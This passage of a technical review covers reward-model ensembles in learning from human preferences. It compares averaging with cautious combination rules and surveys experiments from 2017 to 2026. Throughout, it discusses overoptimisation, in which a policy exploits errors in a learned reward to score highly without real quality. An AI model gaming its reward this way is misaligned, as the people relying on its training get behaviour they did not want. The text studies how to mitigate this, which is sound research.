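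DRTS and DeltaUCB use the ensemble's spread. DRTS draws random plausible rewards and picks one response that scores high and another that scores low, while DeltaUCB uses the upper and lower ends of each response's plausible range. But no method in the comparison pairs the responses with the highest and lowest mean scores, so it is unclear how much the spread contributed beyond the mean. The chat models trained directly on the chosen comparisons, so the experiment did not test using the ensemble's mean as a reward.

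#### Replacing the ensemble with a distribution

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compare a five-member ensemble with a method that keeps a probability distribution over reward models. Each ensemble member trains on all the comparisons collected so far, with no resampling. The alternative, called PreferenceEKF, works in these steps:

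1. Train one network on a small initial set of comparisons and record how its parameters change.
2. Find the 200 directions in parameter space that best describe those changes.
3. Keep a normal distribution over positions along these directions, and update it with an extended Kalman filter after each new answer.
4. Draw as many reward models from this distribution as needed.

Restricting the distribution to 200 directions makes the calculation feasible. The reward networks had two layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between those layers alone. A normal distribution over these weights would need more than 8 million variances and covariances, while one over 200 directions needs 20,100. Updating the distribution requires only the latest answer, whereas updating the ensemble requires training on all the earlier answers again so that their effect isn't lost.

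The researchers tested both methods on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 comparisons each, generating the answers from the Bradley-Terry model. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out answers as well as or better than the ensemble and ran about five times as fast. It normally drew 100 reward models, but it remained the most successful method when limited to five. On the one task where the researchers examined calibration, PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error, but the ensemble had a slightly better Brier score when it chose its own questions.

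They also found that the rule for choosing questions mattered. With a rule called information gain, every method learned at least as well from chosen questions as from random ones. Neither disagreement nor the uncertainty of the average prediction achieved this for all methods. Information gain is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. For members that are close together, it is approximately

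variance of the members' probabilities / (2P(1 − P))

where P is their average. The same variance counts almost three times as much at P = 0.9 as at P = 0.5. The rule thus favours pairs on which the members disagree but a person's answer is likely to contain little noise. A better rule might have helped Gleave and Irving as well, though it could not have repaired disagreement that was only weakly related to error.

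To test the learned rewards, Zhou and Biyik labelled existing recordings with the average reward over the ensemble or the sampled models, then trained policies on the labelled data. All the methods produced similar policies, which performed as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. The policies learned only from recorded behaviour, so they had little opportunity to exploit errors in the averaged reward.

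## Training a policy on the averaged reward

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward for every step, but people judge few of those steps. In a full Atari run, Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 comparisons between clips of 25 steps, which cover at most 275,000 of the run's 50 million steps. The averaged reward has to replace human judgement on the remaining steps, including behaviour that no labeller has seen.

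### One turn of the loop

The 2017 method runs three processes side by side:

1. The policy acts. Every member scores each step, the mean of the normalised scores becomes the reward, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy.
2. The software cuts clips from the resulting behaviour and sends selected pairs to people.
3. The members train on the answers collected so far, and their new parameters go back to the first process.

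The processes run asynchronously. On Atari, the ensemble members typically processed one label for every ten steps the agent took, enough for more than a thousand passes through the latest 3,000 labels over a whole run.

For the Atari games, the first process uses advantage actor-critic (A2C). This algorithm trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward is still to come. Sixteen copies of the game run in parallel, and after every five steps the algorithm computes

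advantage = reward over the five steps + prediction at the end − prediction at the start

Suppose the five averaged rewards add up to 0.10 while the critic's prediction falls from 2.00 to 1.95. The advantage is +0.05, so play went slightly better than expected, and the update makes the chosen actions more likely. A negative advantage makes them less likely. (The full calculation also shrinks rewards by a factor of 0.99 for each step they lie in the future.)

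For the simulated robots, the researchers used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). It also uses advantages, but limits how far each update can move the policy, measured by the KL divergence between the old and new policies.

Untrained reward models give arbitrary scores, and a policy trained on those scores could permanently learn bad behaviour. On Atari, the reward models therefore train for 200 passes through the first comparisons before the policy starts learning.

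### When the reward keeps changing

Each time the members train on new labels, the averaged reward changes, and what the policy learned from the old reward may be wrong. The critic's predictions go out of date first. If retraining lowers the reward for ordinary play from 0.02 to 0.01 per step, the critic still predicts returns based on the old reward for a while, so nearly every action looks worse than expected.

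The policy may also have stopped trying alternatives by the time the reward starts to favour them. TRPO normally relies on its small updates to keep the policy varied, but Christiano and colleagues thought this might not be enough with a changing reward. They added an entropy bonus of 0.01 on every robotics task except the swimmer, where they used 0.001. They adjusted no other setting of the reinforcement learning algorithms.

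A2C and TRPO are on-policy algorithms, which learn from what the current policy has just done and then discard it. This keeps the rewards up to date but requires a lot of experience. Off-policy algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from each one many times. With a learned reward, the buffer fills up with scores from older versions of the reward model. For example, a robot's early crawling might have received 0.8 from a model trained on no examples of walking, whereas the current model would give it 0.1. The algorithm would keep training on the outdated 0.8 and so keep reinforcing crawling.

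*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) rescores the whole replay buffer after every update of the reward model. This makes it possible to use soft actor-critic (SAC), an efficient off-policy algorithm that performs poorly when rewards change. Rescoring substantially improved performance on a simulated four-legged robot trained with 1,400 preference labels.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) don't store rewards, but compute them each time the agent draws a batch of stored steps. Their reward model stays fixed for 100,000 steps at a time, and the agent draws a batch of 32 every four steps, so each period requires at least 800,000 scores. Rescoring a full buffer of a million steps once per period would take about as much computation. Averaging three reward models triples the number of scores with either method. The critic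 still has to relearn its predictions from the new rewards in both cases.

Averaging reduces the problem because the mean score changes less from one refit to the next than a single member's score does. Suppose the members train on the same triples twice, with new resamples and new random starts the second time. In the notation of the variance formula, the change in a single member's score then has variance 2(1 − c)s², and the change in the mean of three members has a third of that variance. In practice the members usually continue from their current parameters, so both changes are smaller, but the mean still changes less.

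PEBBLE and *B-Pref* both use three reward models and give stability as the reason. Neither paper mentions resampling, so these are best regarded as seed ensembles, and neither explains how the three outputs are combined into one reward.

### The mean reward gives the mean return

Let Jᵢ(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect if member i supplies the rewards. With M members, the expected total under the averaged reward is

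J(π) = (J₁(π) + J₂(π) + … + J_M(π)) / M

A policy's expected return under the averaged reward is the average of its expected returns under the ensemble members, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The total reward is a sum over steps, and each step's reward is an average over members, so one can add up each member's rewards first and then average the totals. Discounting doesn't change this, since it multiplies every member's reward for a step by the same factor. An entropy bonus or a KL penalty doesn't depend on the members, so it carries over unchanged.

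Training on the averaged reward is thus the right choice for someone who considers each member equally likely to be correct and wants the highest return on average. It is indifferent to how evenly the members share the credit. Suppose two members give three policies the following returns:

| Policy | Member 1 | Member 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Q | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| R | 7 | 7 | 7 |

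Each member assigns its highest return to a different behaviour, but the compromise R has the highest mean. If the policy then discovers a variant of P that raises member 1's return to 16, the variant's mean is 8 and training shifts the policy from R to the variant, even though member 2 still assigns it a return of zero. Normalising the members only partly limits this, because the return for exceptional behaviour can lie far outside the range used to set a member's scale.

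#### One member at a time

The gradient of J, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the return, is likewise the mean of the members' gradients. One could therefore pick a member at random for each update and use only its rewards. The expected step would be the same as with the mean, but each update would need fewer reward-model evaluations.

However, the steps would be noisier, because their variance is the average variance of a step on one member plus the variance between the members' gradients. Suppose the gradients for one parameter are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2. The mean is 0.2, but the standard deviation between members is 0.33, and one step in three goes the wrong way even with no other noise.

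The algorithm has to draw a new member often, since a policy that trains on one member for long will learn to exploit that member's errors. The equality is also exact only for plain gradient steps. Many optimisers, including the one used for the Atari policies, divide each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so noisier gradients also lead to smaller steps. The reward networks of 2017 were so small that evaluating three of them took little compute, and evaluating only one would hardly have saved enough to justify the noise. With large language models as reward models, the saving could be large enough to justify it.

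### How selection turns noise into overestimates

Training favours behaviours with high scores, including those that the reward model scores too highly. The more the model's errors vary, the larger this overestimate. The earlier results on variance didn't cover this effect because they concerned behaviours chosen without regard to score.

Best-of-n sampling is the easiest case to calculate. Let the responses' true values be normally distributed with variance V around a mean of zero, and let the reward model add an independent, normally distributed error with variance E. If m is the expected largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the response with the highest score has on average

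true value = m × V / √(V + E)

overestimate = m × E / √(V + E)

For n = 16, m is 1.77. With V = 1 and E = 1, the chosen response has an expected true value of 1.25, and the reward model overestimates it by 1.25 on average. With a perfect reward model, the expected true value would be 1.77.

Now suppose there are five members, each with an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two members on the same response have a correlation of 0.5. The error variance of the mean is 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6. The chosen response is now worth 1.40, and the overestimate falls to 0.84. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of responses.

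| Responses | True value, one model | Overestimate, one model | True value, five members | Overestimate, five members | True value, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.98 | 1.19 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.56 | 1.54 | 3.24 |

The response chosen using the ensemble has a true value 12% higher than the one chosen using a single model, regardless of the number of responses compared. The difference therefore grows from 0.09 points with 4 responses to 0.27 with 1,000. An unlimited number of members would reduce the error variance only to 0.5 and raise the true value of the response chosen from 16 to 1.44.

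A single reward model would need to choose from about 25 responses to match the 1.40 that the five members reach with 16. Scoring 16 responses with five members takes 80 evaluations, against 25 for the single model, so sampling more responses is more efficient if generating them takes little compute. This works only as long as choosing from more responses keeps raising the true value, which is guaranteed when errors are normal and independent but not with real reward models.

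The comparison also assumes that each member is as accurate as the single model, but a bagged member trains on fewer distinct triples. If that raised each member's error variance from 1 to 1.67, with the correlation still at 0.5, the mean of five would have an error variance of 1, the same as the single model.

#### The same example with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight λ gives a similar result. If the true value and the error are normally distributed, reweighting the responses by e^(reward/λ) raises the average true value by V/λ and the average error by E/λ, and the KL divergence is (V + E)/(2λ²).

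With λ = 1, training on the single model and training on the five-member average both produce a true gain of exactly 1. Averaging lowers the overestimate from 1 to 0.6 and the KL divergence from 1 to 0.8, but it improves the true gain only if λ is reduced. When λ is low enough that the ensemble's policy also reaches a KL divergence of 1, its true gain is 1.12, or 12% more than the single model's, as with best-of-n. An experimenter who compared only the true gains at the same λ would conclude that averaging has no effect.

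#### Rare, large errors

Normally distributed errors are almost never very large. Suppose instead that a reward model scores 99% of responses exactly right and overrates the remaining 1%, picked at random, by 10 points. The error variance is 0.99, nearly the same as before. The next table gives the approximate true value of the chosen response.

| | Best of 16 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.5 | 1.1 |
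| Five members, independent errors | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Five members, identical errors | 1.5 | 1.1 |

With one reward model, choosing from more responses makes the result worse, an effect called overoptimisation. An overrated response is always chosen if there is one, and the chance of there being at least one rises from 15% among 16 responses to 63% among 100.

If the five members make these mistakes independently, averaging usually shrinks a mistake from 10 points to 2. This helps when choosing among 100 responses, because a good response can often outscore a mediocre one with 2 undeserved points. With 16 responses, averaging makes the choice slightly worse, because there is only a 45% chance that all five members score every response correctly, and 2 undeserved points are still often enough for a mediocre response to win. Lower error variance therefore doesn't guarantee a better choice when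 errors are rare and large. Averaging also changes nothing if all members overrate the same responses.

Two further assumptions fail in a real training run. The first is that errors are the same size everywhere. Errors tend to be larger for behaviour unlike that in the triples, because the members have little data about it. The second is that the policy chooses once from a fixed set of candidates. In training, the policy keeps moving towards whatever scored well, so a single overrated behaviour that it can reproduce may come to dominate its output.

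#### New labels as a correction

The 2017 loop also corrects errors in the reward model during training. When the policy exploits an error, clips of that behaviour appear in the comparisons, people prefer the alternatives, and the next refit lowers that behaviour's score. The Pong agents that learned to avoid losing points but not to score any were trained without this correction.

Ibarz and colleagues tested what happens when this correction stops. They froze the reward models from their most successful runs on nine Atari games and used them to train new agents from scratch. No agent did significantly better than in the original runs. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents did much worse, and their predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. When labels continued to be added during training, the researchers saw only temporary drops of this kind.

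The experiment used single reward models, so it does not show how long an averaged reward would have remained reliable. It does suggest that when new labels are collected during training, an averaged reward mainly has to guide the policy well until the next labels arrive, whereas a reward model trained once and then frozen has to do so for the whole of training.

### The results of 2017

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop with three reward models on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the true reward from the agent and used it only to measure performance and, in some runs, to generate preference labels automatically.

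With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all the robotics tasks, though training was less stable and varied more between runs. With 1,400 automatic labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward may give more useful guidance because it also rewards behaviour that usually precedes success. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as automatic ones to equally efficient, except on the four-legged Ant, where they were clearly better because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

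The Atari games were harder, and the results were mixed:

- On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 automatic labels were enough to match or come close to training on the true reward.
- On Seaquest and Q*bert, agents eventually came near that level but learned more slowly.
- On Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a good deal without ever reaching it.
- On Enduro, a racing game, A2C rarely passes another car by chance and so finds little to learn from. People rewarded any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their 5,500 labels outperformed the one trained on the true reward.

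On most games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of automatic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer automatic labels. With human labels, the Q*bert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

The researchers also taught behaviours that had no reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to answer. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars from about 1,300.

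The averaged reward was thus good enough to learn from on most tasks. The ablations, in which the researchers removed one component at a time, give only indirect evidence about whether a single reward model would have been just as good.

### Removing the ensemble

In the "no ensemble" ablation, Christiano and colleagues trained one reward model instead of three. The full method chooses questions by how much the models disagree, which can't be measured with one model, so they also had to choose questions at random. Any difference in results could therefore come from either change. The researchers say choosing by disagreement did harm on some tasks. On those tasks, removing the ensemble could look like an improvement even if averaging had helped.

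The fairer comparison is with the "random queries" ablation, which kept three members but chose its questions at random.

| Run | Reward models | Choice of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3 | By disagreement |
| Random queries | 3 | At random |
| No ensemble | 1 | At random |

The first two rows differ only in how the questions were chosen, and the last two differ only in the number of reward models. The researchers plotted the learning curves for all these runs but drew no conclusion about averaging from them.

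Only large effects would stand out in these curves, because each robotics curve averages five runs and each Atari curve three. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 0.63 for robotics and 0.82 for Atari. The automatic labels also left less noise for resampling to expose and averaging to remove, because they always favoured the clip with the higher true reward and so never contradicted each other.

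The last two rows also cannot separate the effect of resampling from the effect of averaging in general. That would require a run with three members trained on the same triples, which the ablations did not include. It is unclear whether the single model trained on all the triples or on one resample. If it trained on one resample, the missing data would be part of its disadvantage.

Ablations of other parts of the method gave clearer results. On the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than fitting the reward model to the true total reward of each clip, probably because those totals vary widely. On Atari, where the researchers clipped the rewards, neither approach was consistently better. The reward model learned much less from comparisons of single frames than from comparisons of clips.

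### What later methods kept

Ibarz and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2017 paper, dropped the ensemble from its Atari reward model but kept nearly everything else, including the validation split and the allowance for random answers. The 2017 paper had not fully described the normalisation, which Ibarz and colleagues computed over the clips in the labelled data once every 100,000 steps. To prevent overfitting, they added noise to the input images and penalised large rewards.

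Their stated objection to the ensemble concerns the choice of questions. Choosing by disagreement had not improved on random choice, and it slowed down the reward model's updates. They do not report a test of averaging. Their paper does compare game scores with those of 2017, in runs where neither method used demonstrations:

| Game | One model, 6,800 labels | Three averaged, 5,500 labels | One model, 3,400 labels | Three averaged, 3,300 labels |
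|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 0 | 1,400 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 5,800 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 800 |

Neither column is consistently higher, and the differences may have nothing to do with averaging. The single-model agents used DQN, an off-policy algorithm, while the 2017 agents used A2C, which has trouble learning Enduro, for example, even from the true reward. The table does show that a single, heavily regularised reward model can support learning on most of these games when labels keep arriving.

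PEBBLE returned to three reward models but mostly did not use their disagreement to choose pairs. Its standard rule picks the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50%, which needs only one prediction per pair. This rule and choosing by disagreement both beat random choice on the four-legged robot, but neither helped on two simpler robots, Walker and Cheetah. In *B-Pref*, rules based on uncertainty again did best on the four-legged robot, even though they selected more pairs that the simulated labeller marked as ties.

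With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched the performance of SAC trained on the true reward on all three robots. The PEBBLE paper's version of the 2017 method did not match its own algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also had an advantage in this comparison, because its agents first explored with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the first clips would show more varied behaviour. *B-Pref* gave both methods this exploration phase and the same rule for choosing which clips to compare, and PEBBLE still did better in most environments. Since both methods used three reward models, this result is stronger evidence for reusing stored experience than for ensembles.

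#### A direct test with inconsistent labellers

In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) compared an ensemble with a single reward model under conditions where averaging should help more. They simulated 100 labellers for each task, who differed in how randomly they chose, how short-sighted they were, how often they made mistakes (up to 20% of the time) and when they declared a tie. PEBBLE, which their method builds on, did far worse with these labellers than with a perfect one, earning about half the return on Walker.

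In their method, each reward model first turns its input into a normal distribution over a set of hidden variables, and then computes the reward from a draw. A strong penalty keeps this distribution close to a standard normal one. If a model's distribution stays close to the standard one for some input, the model has extracted little information about it, and the researchers treat it as unsure. The final reward is a weighted mean, with each member's weight proportional to

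e^(KL divergence from the standard normal distribution)

For divergences of 3, 2 and 1, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With divergences of 8, 2 and 1, the first member gets more than 99% of the weight, so the ensemble is effectively one model. The weights also change from step to step, so the expected return is no longer the plain mean of the members' returns.

On Walker, performance dropped clearly with a single reward model. Training fluctuated severely with a plain mean and was much steadier with the weighted mean. Each result comes from five runs on one task. The paper does not mention resampling, so its results are at most evidence about seed ensembles.

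The two comparisons also don't test the plain mean against the single model, which is the comparison that matters most here. Both test the weighted mean, one against the single model and the other against the plain mean. The fluctuations do show that averaging a few reward models is not always enough to steady training when labellers contradict one another. They don't show that weighting by confidence is safe, since a member can be confidently wrong, and a policy that finds such a case would gain more from it under these weights than under equal ones.

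## The mean compared with more cautious rules in language models

A response can earn a high averaged reward because every member scores it well or because one member greatly overrates it, and the mean treats these cases alike. Researchers working on language models have tried two more cautious ways of combining the scores. The minimum rewards the policy with the lowest member score. The variance penalty starts from the mean and subtracts a charge for disagreement:

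penalised score = mean − u × variance

The variance is the spread of the members' scores around their mean, and u sets the size of the charge.

### What caution gains and what it costs

Suppose five members score three responses as follows, with u = 0.5.

| Response | Member scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2 | 0 | −6 |
| B | 1.5 from all five | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
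| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, −4 | 1.6 | −4 | −2.3 |

The mean ranks A above B, although four of the five members give A a score of 0. Both cautious rules rank B above A, and the variance penalty does so for any u above about 0.03. If the score of 10 is an error, using a cautious rule prevents a bad choice.

Response C is the opposite case. Suppose it is really worth 3 and the fifth member underrates it. The mean still puts it just ahead of B, but both cautious rules reject it. Nothing in the scores shows whether the odd one out is wrong or is the only one that is right. (The example also assumes that the members share a zero point, since arbitrary offsets can leave the minimum following a single member.)

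Whether caution helps overall depends on the kind of errors the members make. The next table adds the two cautious rules to the earlier best-of-100 examples, in which a perfect reward model would choose a response worth 2.51 on average.

| Members' errors | One model | Mean of five | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, equally large for all responses | 1.77 | 1.98 | 1.91 | 1.97 |
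| Rare overestimates of 10 points | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If errors are normally distributed, the amount by which the ensemble members disagree about a response is due to chance and is unrelated to whether the response is overrated. Taking the minimum does worse than taking the mean because it uses one score instead of five, while the variance penalty does almost as well as the mean.

When each member instead overrates its own random 1% of responses, disagreement between members reveals the errors. About five in 100 responses get too high a score from some member. The variance penalty rejects those five, and the best of the other 95 is nearly as good as the best of 100. Taking the minimum ignores the inflated scores.

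Rejecting a few good responses by mistake does little harm when there are many to choose from. The harm is greater when one reward model underrates a whole class of good responses. If one model in a five-model ensemble scores every long answer too low, taking the minimum can pass the full error on to the policy, whereas taking the mean passes on a fifth of it. Enlarging the ensemble doesn't fix this, because each new model can introduce another such error.

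### Coste and colleagues' experiment

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three rules on language models. They used seed ensembles, in which all five members trained on the full dataset and differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and the order of the data. They did not give each member less data because, citing Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, they expected that to make the members worse. Their results therefore compare averaging with more cautious rules but do not test resampling.

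A reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, replaced the human labellers and supplied the true reward. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the large reward model labelled the better one. The researchers used one clean set of these labels and one with 25% of them reversed, which is about the rate at which human annotators often disagree. They then trained reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, which reached between 60% and 75% accuracy on held-out comparisons.

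They optimised against these models in two ways. The first was best-of-n with n up to 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4. They stopped there because generating and scoring that many responses to 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The second was 3,000 steps of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes many small updates and is a standard choice for chat models.

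#### Best-of-n

With the 44-million-parameter reward models, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all achieved higher true reward than the five members did on average when used alone. The gain was about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean overoptimised, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not, even at n = 12,500.

These percentages depend on where the true reward has its zero, which preference comparisons don't determine, but win rates do not. With noisy labels and n = 12,500, the response chosen by the mean beat the one chosen by a single model 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty. Overoptimisation had therefore lowered the mean's win rate very little by that point, and most of the benefit came from using five models rather than from the rule for combining them.

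#### Reinforcement learning

The choice of rule mattered more under PPO. The table gives win rates against single reward models with noisy labels, using u = 0.5 for the variance penalty.

| Reward models | Optimisation | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million parameters | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million parameters | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
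| 1.3 billion parameters | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The variance penalty beat the mean by 1.5 to 3.6 points in best-of-n and by 7 to 8 points under PPO. The lead was probably larger under PPO because PPO, unlike best-of-n, can reinforce a rare exploit until the policy uses it often. With the smallest reward models, a policy trained on the mean was no better than one trained on a single model, while the minimum won 57.9% of comparisons, close to the variance penalty. The PPO win rates varied by about 3.5 points depending on which of the five single models served as the opponent, so the exact size of the PPO lead is uncertain.

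Without a KL penalty, both cautious rules reduced overoptimisation under PPO but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without notably lowering true reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which constrained the policy so much that true reward fell. The mean fell in between. With noisy labels, it did best at a weight of 0.1, ten times the weight the cautious rules needed.

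The researchers also tracked how much the members disagreed about the policy's own responses. Under the mean, the members' variance rose almost threefold with clean labels. With noisy labels it started much higher and rose about 2.5-fold. Under the variance penalty, with u = 0.1, it rose by only about 20% with noisy labels. So a policy trained on the mean drifts towards responses that some members score much higher than others. The small rise under the variance penalty is less informative on its own, since that rule penalizes variance directly, but the true reward was also higher under that rule.

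Ensembles of three did noticeably worse than ensembles of four, while ensembles of four and five gave similar results in most cases. Larger reward models and more data also improved the results, and ensembling improved them further. In best-of-n, the member with the worst validation loss was not overoptimised, while some members with better losses were. Choosing a single member in advance by validation loss would therefore not have solved the problem, which helps explain why an ensemble is useful even if some members are better than others.

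### Setting the size of the penalty

Coste and colleagues chose u by trial and found that most reasonable values worked. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it from theory. They imagine an opponent who shifts weight between the members to make a response look as bad as possible. The opponent pays for this in proportion to the KL divergence between the new weights and equal ones, at a price of τ. The best strategy gives each member a weight proportional to e^(−score/τ), and the response ends up with

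cautious score = −τ × ln(average of e^(−score/τ))

The mean, the variance penalty and the minimum lie on one scale of caution, set by τ. If τ is very large, the weights barely shift and the formula gives the mean. As τ approaches zero, weight can shift freely to the lowest score and the formula gives the minimum. In between, if the possible scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the variance penalty with u = 1/(2τ).

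The scores of response A are far from normal, and there the variance penalty departs from the full formula:

| τ | Full formula | Variance penalty with u = 1/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.22 | −6 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | −78 |

The full formula always stays between the minimum, 0, and the mean, 2. The variance penalty can drop below every member's score, which, as Hahami and colleagues note, no weighting of the members could justify. This happens because variance counts an unusually high score against a response as much as an unusually low one. Suppose five members score a response 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12, and all score response B 1.5. With u = 0.5, the first response's penalised score is 4 − 8 = −4, so the variance penalty chooses B even though every member ranks it lower, which the minimum and the mean can never do.

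The right u also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so u has to be halved to keep the same ranking. Anyone who normalises the members' scores differently needs a new u.

To avoid tuning, the paper proposes setting τ equal to the weight of the KL penalty, though it acknowledges that the two can differ. That default looks far too strong for the 2023 experiments, because a KL weight of 0.01 would imply u = 50, a hundred times the value that worked best in best-of-n. The paper's argument is theoretical, so it offers no experimental results to compare with these.

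Small ensembles also estimate variance poorly. If the scores are normally distributed, the typical relative error of an estimate from n members is √(2/(n − 1)), which is 100% for three members, 71% for five and 47% for ten. A policy trained with the variance penalty can therefore raise its reward by finding responses on which the members happen to agree, as well as by finding good responses.

### Tests on newer models

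These experiments date from 2023, and researchers now routinely use reward models several times larger than the largest one tested. The evidence on how the rules rank is mixed, and Eisenstein and colleagues found little difference between them. Some later work nevertheless treats the ranking as settled. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), for instance, uses only the minimum and the variance penalty, calling them the more effective methods.

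#### Accuracy on fixed comparisons

In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models with 8 billion parameters each, following the settings of Coste and colleagues. They evaluated the rules on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for testing reward models. The mean was right in 84.8% of comparisons, the variance penalty in 84.0%, a single model in 82.9% and the minimum in 82.4%.

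One would expect this order when nobody has optimised anything against the scores. Benchmark responses were not selected for being overrated, so a cautious rule has little to correct and mostly adds noise, as in the example with normal errors. Offsets between the members could have lowered the minimum's accuracy further. The benchmark supports averaging as a way to make a reward model more accurate, but it cannot show which rule best resists exploitation by a policy trained on that rule's scores.

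Sun and colleagues also checked whether the members disagreed more on unfamiliar material, such as mathematics, legal questions and text in Chinese or Japanese, and found that they disagreed about as much as on ordinary chat. They were presenting a competing method, but the result is a problem for the variance penalty, which protects only where disagreement rises with error. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between two reward models trained with different seeds barely correlated with quality on ordinary responses but correlated closely with it on unusual ones. This suggests that the penalty becomes useful mainly once a policy has moved far from its starting point.

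#### Average results and bad runs

Caution may also affect the risk of a bad outcome more than the average outcome. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with 2 billion parameters on the same data. They then trained 80 policies in each of two arms, using the mean as the reward in both. One arm had an ordinary KL penalty. In the other, they multiplied the penalty on each response by the variance of the reward models' scores, which discourages the policy from making a response much more likely when the models disagree about it. This rule differs from subtracting the variance, though both use the same information.

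A separate reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied the true reward, which averaged 0.31 with the ordinary penalty and 0.34 with the weighted one. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the estimated risk of ending up worse than the starting policy was 29% with the ordinary penalty and 5% with the weighted one. This risk would matter more than the average to someone who trains a single policy and cannot tolerate a bad run.

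The weighting may also have made the KL penalty stronger overall. Some of the reduction in risk could then come from policies staying closer to the reference model, and an ordinary KL penalty with a larger weight might have achieved that part of the reduction too. The policy in this experiment was GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so the numbers may not carry over to current systems.

#### Repeated rounds of labelling

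Coste and colleagues collected all their labels before training the policy and left open whether ensembles would help when new labels keep arriving. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi studied that situation over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, the latest policy wrote new responses, a 7-billion-parameter model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model. They then trained the policy on the newest reward model alone, on the mean of all the reward models so far, or on their minimum.

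With 70 million parameters per reward model, the mean gave no significant gain over the newest model alone. With 160 million, the mean and the minimum both improved considerably. By the fourth round they came close to the best method, which was to train one reward model on the pooled labels from all rounds.

Each member of these ensembles was trained on data from a different round, rather than with a different seed or on a bootstrap resample. The early members had not been trained on anything like the later policy's responses, so including them made this a harsh test of averaging. Still, the success of pooling is a reason for caution about any method that trains each member on only part of the labels.

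The later studies support Coste and colleagues' finding that averaging usually does no harm and often improves on a single model, but they don't confirm a fixed ranking of the three rules. The minimum did worse than a single model on RewardBench, yet matched the variance penalty in most of the 2023 results. The results disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. The more cautious rules help most clearly when reinforcement learning optimizes a policy heavily against noisy reward models, and help least on fixed comparisons.

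### What resampled members would add

None of these experiments resampled the comparisons. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes bootstrapped datasets as an optional addition to ensembles that already differ by seed. In theoretical work, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum over an ensemble whose members are tied to different subsets of the data. It studies direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

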